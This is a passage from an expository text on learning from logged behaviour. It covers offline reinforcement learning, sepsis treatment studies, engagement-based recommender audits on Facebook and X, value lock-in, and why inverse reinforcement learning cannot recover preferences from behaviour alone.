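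The learner then fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(s′), which averages over outcomes and so keeps it from mistaking a lucky recovery for a good decision. Finally, the learner clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high Q relative to V. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over actions the data don't support.

### Pessimism and coverage

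Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, worked out how much a log must contain. Their method works backwards from the last decision and subtracts a penalty, Γ(s, a), from each estimated value. With high probability, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimation error. It is the same term as the exploration bonus in the hiring study, but subtracted instead of added.

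In simple cases, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, n. If the penalty is 50/√n, the medium dose scores 70 − 5 = 65 and the low dose about 48, while the high dose, with no records, gets the lowest possible score. If only four patients had received the medium dose, its penalty would be 25 and its score 45, so the learner would choose the standard treatment and miss the best policy.

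Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

2 Σ E*[Γ(s, a)],

where the sum is over the steps and E* averages over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter. Earlier theory often required the log to cover every state and action. Here, only the best policy's path matters. A log full of bad decisions does no harm if it also contains the good ones, since the penalty stops a rarely tried action from winning by luck. If the log covers the best path well, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded sequences, at least in the linear models for which they derived this rate.

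Nobody can check this condition from the log alone, because that would require knowing the best policy. The theorem also assumes that the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the recorded state and action. An unmeasured confounder violates this assumption, and the penalty does not correct for it.

### Joining parts of mediocre records

Suppose one recorded walk through a building goes from the entrance to a junction and on to a dead end. Another starts in a side room, passes the same junction and reaches the exit. No record runs from the entrance to the exit. Q-learning gives the junction a high value because the exit can be reached from it, and therefore also gives a high value to the first step from the entrance. A clone, which imitates the recorded choices, would turn into the dead end about half the time. Training the clone only on successful walks would not help,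 because it would then have no data about the entrance.

Kostrikov and colleagues found that joining parts of different records takes many rounds of updating. Methods that estimate the logging policy's values and then improve the policy only once did well at simple walking tasks but very poorly in mazes that required such joining.

Offline reinforcement learning isn't always better than cloning. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, 2022) proved that no method can beat cloning in the worst case when the log comes from a perfect expert in the same conditions the learner will face. The reward helps when only a few decisions are critical. In a wide corridor, for example, many directions are fine, and the reward helps the learner discover this, whereas a clone is trained to match every turn the expert made.

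Reward-based learning also benefits from a log that includes mistakes. If such a log covers the best policy's path, the bound on the offline learner's shortfall grows with the square root of the task's length, while cloning's grows in direct proportion. Making a task a hundred times longer would then multiply the first bound by ten and the second by a hundred. The experiments included three tasks with a simulated robot arm, using the same amount of data in each case:

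| Task | Cloning, expert data | Conservative Q-learning, expert data, untuned | The same, tuned | Conservative Q-learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Failed attempts were very informative here, because the reward marked them as failures. But the untuned method was no better than cloning overall, and people who have only a log can't tune a method by trying policies out. Kumar, Hong and colleagues tuned their method using the log alone. On demonstrations by people controlling a simulated hand, its advantage over cloning nearly disappeared. The tuned method was ahead by 7 points at hammering and by 1 at handling a pen, but behind by 7 at opening a door. Both methods failed completely at moving an object.

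Much of this early evidence came from the D4RL benchmark. According to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), learners had saturated its standard tasks by 2024, and researchers have moved to a harder benchmark, OGBench. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses 50 OGBench tasks, including mazes, puzzles and cube stacking. OGBench's logs don't show anyone carrying out the task being tested, so a learner has to assemble a solution from unrelated behaviour.

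This is still difficult. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports results for thirteen methods on a large OGBench maze with five tasks. Averaged across the tasks, plain cloning succeeded 25 percent of the time, implicit Q-learning 34 percent and the best method 71 percent. Implicit Q-learning had a 92 percent success rate on one task and zero on three others. A learner that joins records well in one part of a maze may therefore fail elsewhere in the same maze.

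### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

These learners can do well even when trained on the wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by minus one. They trained around 16,000 learners using five algorithms. On the hopping robot, which is supposed to move forward quickly without falling, learners with the wrong rewards often beat both the logging policy and a clone of it, and some beat learners with the true reward.

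This happened because people stopped recording whenever the robot fell, so the log contained almost nothing about what happens after a fall. A pessimistic learner gives low values to anything that leads outside the log, so it keeps the robot upright whatever the reward is. Li, Misra and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it is given, subject to staying within the log's states and actions over the long run, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays within them is good.

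The effect disappears when the log lacks this helpful bias. For a simulated running robot, every recording lasted 1,000 steps however well the robot ran, and learners with wrong rewards mostly did no better than a clone. Learners with wrong rewards also did worse on logs that combined the behaviour of many different policies, because they could stay within the log in many ways, some of them bad. A more varied log therefore raises the best performance a learner can reach, but makes the learner more dependent on having the right reward.

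Li, Misra and colleagues suggest measuring a log's helpful bias with the score

J* / (J* − J_wrong),

where J* is the best achievable total reward and J_wrong is the true reward earned by the worst of the three learners with wrong rewards. If J* is 100 and that learner earns 80, the score is 5. If it earns 20, the score is 1.25. They recommend including wrong rewards in any evaluation, to find out how much of a learner's success comes from the reward.

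Success on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward was right. Suppose a hospital's programmers accidentally reverse the sign of the reward for survival. If all the doctors in the log were competent and treated patients in similar ways, a pessimistic learner might still give reasonable treatment, and nobody would notice. The mistake could become dangerous if the hospital added more varied records or relaxed the pessimism to get better results.

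A learner that stays close to the log also keeps the habits of the people who made it. If recruiters never interview theatre graduates, a pessimistic learner will not interview them either, even if its reward measures job performance perfectly. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that a log's bias can conflict with what the user wants, in which case training with the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. People can also use this tendency deliberately. When the researchers deleted unsafe steps from the data before training, ordinary offline learners did about as well as specialised safety methods in most of the tasks.

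### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. They adjust both repeatedly, so hospital records contain the long sequences of decisions that offline reinforcement learning needs.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. Their learner chose doses of fluid and vasopressor to maximise expected survival at 90 days, scored from −100 to +100. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. They reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doses matched its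 recommendations.

The second finding could arise even if the dose made no difference. Suppose that 10 percent of mildly ill patients and 50 percent of severely ill patients die whatever the dose. The learner recommends a moderate dose for everyone, and doctors give that dose to 80 of 100 mildly ill patients and 20 of 100 severely ill patients. Mortality is then 18 percent among patients whose dose matched the recommendation and 42 percent among the rest. Checking the result in other hospitals would not reveal the problem if doctors there also gave unusual doses to their sickest patients.

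Adjusting for recorded severity helps, but it can't account for factors the hospital didn't record. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that learned sepsis policies assume there is no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true because doctors also act on impressions they never write down. It recommends treating the results as hypotheses.

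Estimating the policy's value is also difficult, because inverse propensity weighting multiplies the weights from every step. If a doctor has an even chance each hour of doing what a new policy recommends, only about one record in a million will match that policy for 20 hours, so the estimate can depend on a few patients. Jeter (2019) questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment and complained that medical research of this kind received relatively little oversight. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, still described a "severe evaluation challenge".

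### The timing of vasopressin

A more recent study asked a narrower question. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a learner to decide each hour whether to start it. They used records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 others:

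| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score at that point (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 9 to 27 percent) when treatment matched the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. This evaluation is much easier than the AI Clinician's because there are only two possible actions. The data also come from enough hospitals that the result is unlikely to reflect the peculiarities of just one.

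Among other checks for confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether following the rule appeared to affect something it could not plausibly affect, namely whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered block of time. But the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, both of which could influence a doctor's choice of drugs and the patient's chance of survival.

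Randomised trials give less reason for optimism. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians on reading such studies, reports that drugs of this type multiplied the risk of death by 0.95 in earlier trials (range 0.87 to 1.04). It describes the new study's benefit as larger than expected and advises caution. The comparison isn't exact, because the trials tested whether to give the drug, while the learner decided when to give it. Subgroup analyses in one trial suggest that timing matters. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician, said the new study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

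A randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho will provide better evidence on timing. According to its published protocol, each hospital alternates between periods of starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and periods of waiting until it reaches 0.4. The threshold depends on the period, so sicker patients don't systematically get a different one. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Because the trial compares two fixed thresholds, even clearly fewer deaths with the lower one would not show that the learned rule is better than simply telling doctors to start earlier. The team that developed the learned rule plans to introduce it in hospitals, which could allow a direct test.

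### Survival as a reward

Survival is a much better reward than a click. Nearly every patient in intensive care wants it, and hospitals record it for everyone they treat, so the log does not have the selective labels of the hiring data. But a reward based only on survival at 90 days gives the same score to someone who has gone home in good health and someone who is still on a ventilator. It also counts a death as a failure when the patient had refused further treatment and the doctors respected that decision. If two treatments have equal survival, training on this reward does not teach a learner to prefer one over the other, even if one leaves many more patients disabled.

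Kalimouttou and colleagues used a reward that combined death in hospital with blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. The additional measures let the learner track how a patient is doing hour by hour. With only a single result at the end of a stay, it would be hard to tell which decision helped. But the reward then also depends on how the researchers weight the measures, so they repeated their analysis with equal weights.

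The norepinephrine dose is the most questionable of these measures. In randomised trials, vasopressin reduced the need for drugs like norepinephrine, but the evidence that it saved lives was weak. If the reward rises when the norepinephrine dose falls, starting vasopressin will tend to raise the reward whether or not the patient benefits. A doctor may reasonably want a lower dose to limit side effects, but for most patients a lower dose matters only if it helps them recover better.

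## When recorded choices differ from what people want

Researchers chose the rewards in the sepsis studies, but a website's reward usually comes from what its users do, such as clicking or watching. Its operator then has to infer what they want from that behaviour. Revealed preferences are the wants inferred from people's choices by assuming that they choose what they want. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Considered preferences are what they would want after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts.

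What a person chooses, what she says she wants, and what she would want on reflection can all differ. Suppose a reader opens every celebrity story on a news site, tells a survey that she wants more science, and would decide on reflection to spend less time reading news at all. The site's log records her clicks and the survey records her request for science, but neither records what she would want on reflection. Researchers can only estimate that, for instance by seeing what people choose when they have plenty of time.

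### The case for trusting choices

The main argument for relying on choices is that people have to give something up to make them. The reader loses nothing by asking for more science, but reading it would take time she could spend on something else, so her choices show how much she wants it compared with the alternatives. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) notes that economists have often given revealed preferences priority for similar reasons. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Choices are also far more plentiful than survey answers, and an operator who overrides them in the name of what people "really" want can easily become patronising.

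But the argument is weaker when a choice commits someone to little. An employer that hires someone commits to paying a salary, whereas a user who pauses over a post gives up a few seconds. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites and found that some actions involve much more careful thought than others. Platforms often combine more and less deliberate actions. According to a New York Times report that Agan and colleagues cite, TikTok ranked videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and viewing time, with no apparent adjustment for how deliberate each action is.

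### Hurried choices

Agan and colleagues argue that people who choose quickly fall back on gut reactions, including a tendency to favour people like themselves, that they would not endorse on reflection. In their model, u is how much a user wants to see a post, and g is one if the post's author is outside the user's group and zero otherwise. The probability of a click is

1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg))),

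where b is the strength of the bias and is larger when people choose in a hurry. If u is 1, the user clicks on a post from their own group 73 percent of the time. An equally attractive post from an outsider gets a click 69 percent of the time when b is 0.2, and 62 percent when b is 0.5. An algorithm that ranks posts by clicks will therefore place outsiders' posts lower, although the user wants them just as much. The formula makes sense only for posts that people want to see, because when u is negative the same bias would increase clicks on outsiders' posts.

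A recommender can also enlarge the bias in its data. It predicts a new post's click rate from the average for posts with similar recorded features, which may include the author's group or clues to it. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual posts but keeps the difference between groups. Agan and colleagues simulated posts whose click rates were one percentage point higher on average for the user's own group. Recorded features varied the rates with a standard deviation of 1 point, and unrecorded features with a standard deviation of 5. With these numbers, a randomly chosen own-group post has a higher click rate than a randomly chosen outsider's post 56 percent of the time, but a higher predicted rate 76 percent of the time. Sorting by prediction therefore turns a small average difference into a large difference in who appears near the top. The prediction also works like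 a stereotype, because an outsider whose posts get many clicks is still assigned the group's lower average.

The researchers tested the theory with 981 people, who each chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and the name of a person who supposedly recommended it. The names suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random. Rushed participants had five minutes, which the instructions described as not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on each group's choices and used both to rank films for the same set of people, whose choices were not in the training data. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men, which made it simpler to define each participant's own group.

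| Advantage of films recommended by someone of the same race or gender | Unhurried | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, chance that a person chose the film | +1.4 points | +3.1 points |
| First experiment, place in the recommender's ranking | 1.0 higher | 2.7 higher |
| Second experiment, chance that a person chose the film | +0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Second experiment, place in the recommender's ranking | 1.9 higher | 3.3 higher |

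The first experiment fits the theory well. In the second, neither group of men showed a statistically significant preference, but both recommenders did, and the one trained on rushed choices was again more biased. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging makes a weak bias easier to detect. This could account for the bias in both recommenders, but not for the larger bias in the one trained on rushed choices, since the rushed men's estimated bias was slightly smaller than the unhurried men's. Each recommender learned from a single sample of people, so chance patterns in that sample may have contributed.

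A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. All participants were white men in a rush. Those who saw the films in random order favoured their own group by 0.8 points, and those who saw them in the order set by a recommender trained on rushed choices favoured it by 4.3 points. People tend to read a list from the top, so the recommender's bias added to their own, which Agan and colleagues call a "double penalty" for outsiders.

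The first two experiments had conflicting results, so a repeat is worthwhile. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned two further versions, each with 1,600 white men. One would give rushed participants five minutes and the other one minute, because the researchers didn't know how short the time limit must be to make people choose automatically. Each version could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unhurried participants, roughly the size of the original effect. The registration lists no results, and the team does not appear to have published any.

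### Facebook in the United States and India

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks friends' posts, and people mostly react to these quickly as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and 300 surveyed users said they decide more slowly and carefully whether to add them. If hurried choices produce biased algorithms, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

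In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom. They rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 posts in their feed, on a scale from 1 to 7, and a research assistant noted the poster's apparent race. When users wanted two posts equally, News Feed placed the one from someone of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average, with a standard error of 0.21. Rating a post about 0.7 standard deviations higher had the same effect. Users' ratings showed no clear preference between posts from people of their own race and posts from others. Among friend suggestions, people of the user's own race ranked 0.24 places lower, which is within the margin of error.

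The results were similar for 200 users in India, where the groups were Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts from people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher, with a standard error of 0.40. For friend suggestions the gap was about 0.2 places, but with this smaller sample the true figure could have been as high as 0.84.

Another comparison suggests that the double penalty may occur outside the laboratory. In the United States, people of the user's own race wrote 44.7 percent of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5 percent of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9 percent of the ten posts users had most recently reacted to or commented on. The last figure comes from only 102 users, and those ten posts were not necessarily in the feeds those users rated.

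These audits can't establish that hurry is the cause. Facebook's algorithms are secret, and the two audited here differ in more than the speed of the choices they learn from. The researchers also asked users how *familiar* each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted the suggestion, so the two comparisons don't hold the same thing constant. They did rule out one explanation, that Facebook promotes posts from relatives, because the News Feed gap remained among posts from people who weren't family.

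### Staying longer than one wants

A long visit to a social media site may not be good evidence that the user values it, because the user decides to stay only a few seconds at a time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a user to a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

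In their model, each user has two selves. The impulsive one responds only to the item on the screen, while the thoughtful one decides whether to visit at all and leaves when it has had enough, provided the impulsive one lets it. The authors treat the thoughtful self's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, the thoughtful self wants to continue with probability q. Independently of this, an item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, and the user then automatically goes on to the next one. Each item is worth v on average until the thoughtful self has had enough and nothing after that, and the time it takes is always worth W elsewhere. The expected number of items in a visit is

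1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the part after that. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the wanted part lasts five items on average. Making the content more compulsive, and changing nothing else, has these effects:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
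|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

A platform that tracks only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. If it had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising q to 8/9 with p at zero, visits would also have lasted nine items, but the net benefit would have been 9. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by the length of a visit, even if it cares only about its users' welfare.

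Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model. Suppose whatever makes an item more compulsive also makes it more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p increases to 0.5, and falls to zero only when p is about 0.9. Engagement is a good guide to welfare over the first part of this range and a bad one afterwards. The model shows how engagement can rise while welfare falls, but it doesn't establish how often this happens on real platforms.

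### What Twitter's users asked to see

Milli and colleagues investigated this on Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering for at least two minutes. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order, answered questions about each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one:

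| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Users wanted to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expressed anger | +0.47 |
| Author expressed hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader felt better about the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter had found in its own tests that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did. So for political tweets, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted. Across all tweets the two agreed, but only slightly, so engagement contains some information about stated preferences.

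Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and political hostility than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common in both. On Facebook, following stated preferences would have shown people more posts from outside their racial or religious group, whereas here it showed them fewer tweets from outside their political group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference. They also caution that the twenty or so tweets, half of them selected for engagement, may have included few civil ones from the other side.

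A more recent audit helps identify which actions are the problem. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to them. On average, a user's ranking of the values correlated at 0.30 with how often the accounts the user followed expressed those values, but at −0.15 with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. In a repeat of the study, the correlation with the algorithm's promotion was clearly negative for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

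Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to argue, and X is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. They haven't tested this directly, and their data on individual users' actions cover only 961 events from 149 people. Still, the result complicates the argument that actions requiring more effort better reveal what people value, since replies take more effort than likes but matched users' values less closely.

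### The wish to look good

Survey answers can also misstate what people want. A white user might rate a Black friend's post highly because a low rating would look prejudiced, especially if a researcher is watching the screen. News Feed's ranking would then match the user's real preference, and its apparent bias would come from the dishonest rating.

Agan and colleagues reply that they didn't tell participants the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. They argue that a user would have had to keep a running tally of ratings for each group across 60 posts to hide a preference. They add that the same wish to look good should have affected the results for friend suggestions, where they found no bias.

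The first reply is the most convincing. A user could be a little generous to every outsider without keeping a tally, and the question about friend suggestions was about familiarity, which gives people less reason to distort their answers. The Twitter audit provides some indirect support, because its participants readily said they didn't want tweets from the other political side. But people may find that easier to admit than a racial preference.

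Stated preferences can also predict behaviour. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. Returning to a site is itself a choice, so this partly answers the objection that survey answers are unreliable because people don't have to act on them. But a quick rating still isn't a considered preference, and Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain.

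They still propose ways to correct a ranking. A platform could survey a small sample of users, train a model to predict which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than their survey answers would suggest, and adjust everyone's feed accordingly. Without a survey, it could compare a more automatic action, such as lingering on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as commenting. Suppose outsiders' posts do 4 points worse on lingering than on commenting, and the platform has reason to think lingering is three times as biased. The bias would then be 6 points for lingering and 2 for commenting. This comparison works only if automatic bias is the main reason the two actions differ, and the evidence on replies shows that comments can have problems of their own.

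### Values that change after the log was made

Even a considered choice can become outdated. Suppose a firm's managers preferred applicants without children until 2015 and now regret it. A learner trained on twenty years of their decisions will reproduce a preference they no longer hold, and adding more of the old records would reinforce it.

A change of mind can be hard to tell from inconsistency. If someone chooses option A in eight out of ten moral dilemmas in January and in two out of ten similar ones in June, the pooled log shows an even split. That is the best estimate if the variation is random, but if the person has changed their mind, the learner should give the January answers little weight. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports both difficulties in people who made moral choices over repeated sessions. Models trained on different sessions agreed less as time passed, and for people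 whose answers and fitted models were unstable, the models' errors grew. People also seemed to change in different ways, which would call for different remedies.

Over longer periods, societies change their values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues built *ProgressGym* (2024) to test whether a learner can track these changes. They collected mostly English texts from the 13th to the 21st century and trained two language models on each century's writing, to stand in for people of the time. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions and condensed the answers into 19 scores. A learner received feedback from one century's model after another and had to match current values or anticipate later ones.

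Learners that extended past trends into the future had no consistent advantage over learners that updated on the latest feedback. In predicting later values, the more sophisticated forecasting method scored 29.5 against 23.3 for the best updating method under one training technique, but 30.1 against 31.7 under another. The paper describes these results as exploratory and notes that its models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The scoring also counts movement towards later centuries' values as progress. That assumption is easy to accept for the abolition of slavery, but later values aren't better by definition.

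Their larger worry is value lock-in, in which AI systems learn the values of their time and then reinforce them in the people who use the systems. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled how this could happen with beliefs. A group of people each gather evidence about some quantity and consult an AI system that has itself learned from their opinions. They treat its answer as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. The system learns from the resulting overconfidence, and the cycle repeats. With N − 1 people, the group never settles on the truth if

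(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is how much weight the system gives to each person's stated confidence and λ₂ is how much they give to its own. For 100 people, it is enough that both weights exceed a tenth. The proof concerns questions with a correct answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

They looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, by measuring the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three switches to a newer model version. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline after the switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. They call the evidence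 preliminary because something else may have changed at the same times. The measure also captures which subjects people raised, and people can discuss fewer subjects without changing their values.

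## Whether behaviour can reveal values

Even if people's choices are an imperfect guide to what they want, a learner could try to infer what they want by allowing for their mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward that would explain the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible for its reward, and noted that many rewards can fit even then. For example, a reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the most.

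In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell later proposed making AI safe by building machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Human behaviour would be their ultimate source of information. The case for this is that people can't necessarily put their values into words, so nobody could write them down as a fixed reward, while behaviour is plentiful, especially if it includes what people say and write.

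### From choices to a reward

Most work in this field assumes noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which means that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip. The probability of a choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]),

where E[U(c)] is the value the person would expect from the choice and β measures how reliably they pick the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

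Suppose Maria can have dessert or go without each evening. An observer thinks dessert is equally likely to be worth 1 more or 1 less to her than going without. With β = 1, she would eat dessert with probability 0.73 if it is worth more to her and 0.27 if it is worth less. Seeing her eat one dessert raises the observer's probability that she prefers it from 50 to 73 percent. Three in a row raise it to 95 percent, and seven in a row to 99.9 percent.

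This inference depends on β being positive. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or −1, where −1 means that Maria tends to choose what she values less. A week of desserts then fits "she likes dessert and chooses well" and "she dislikes dessert and chooses badly" equally well. The probability that she likes dessert stays at 50 percent, however many she eats. A negative β would be a less odd assumption about a single bad habit than about someone's whole life.

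### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a general argument with three premises:

1. A person's behaviour is the result of applying a planner p to a reward R, which gives the policy π = p(R). The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases.
2. Any reward fits any behaviour under some planner. To prove this, one can simply choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
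3. Preferring simple explanations does not pick out the right planner and reward.

If Maria eats dessert every night, at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| She wants dessert | Do whatever earns the most now | 1 for dessert, 0 for going without |
| She is indifferent and eats from habit | Eat dessert whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| She dislikes dessert and acts against her interest | Do whatever earns the least now | −1 for dessert, 0 for going without |

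A machine meant to help Maria should serve dessert if she wants it and hide it if she dislikes it. Watching her for longer won't show which is true, because all three explanations predict dessert every night. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. It is therefore harder than the problem Ng and Russell noticed, which an observer can largely solve by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

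Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how much harm a wrong guess could do. The regret of a policy is the reward lost by following it instead of the best policy. They apply an earlier theorem, according to which every policy π satisfies

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

So whatever policy the machine follows, some reward that fits the record would make its loss at least half the largest possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If the machine always serves dessert, and Maria values dessert at −1 and going without at 1, she loses the maximum of 2 every evening compared with going without. Tossing a coin would reduce her expected loss to 1 whichever she prefers, but no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

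The bound describes the worst case and gives no probability for it. An observer with good reason to think Maria isn't acting against her own interest can expect to do much better, but that reason has to come from something other than a record of her behaviour.

### What simplicity can settle

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table are among the simplest available, because each adds only a short instruction to the observed policy, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever she does".

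Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a short extra instruction. A sensible account of what Maria wants is therefore about as simple as its exact opposite.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that describes the right answer in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann prove them for "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. This seems fair, because designing a language to favour the right answer would require already knowing it. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanations in the table but allow others that are just as bad.

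Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is *more* complex than these alternatives, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They reason that a full description of the planner would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that the same person may change their mind after hearing an argument. Their claim about complexity is plausible, but the problem with signs remains even if they are wrong.

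An observer may still be able to know what another person wants, but needs some assumption that the behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### Modelling known biases

Researchers can supply the missing assumption by describing particular biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. In its model, a person multiplies the value of something d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day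 30, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 is worth only $55, so the person takes the $100.

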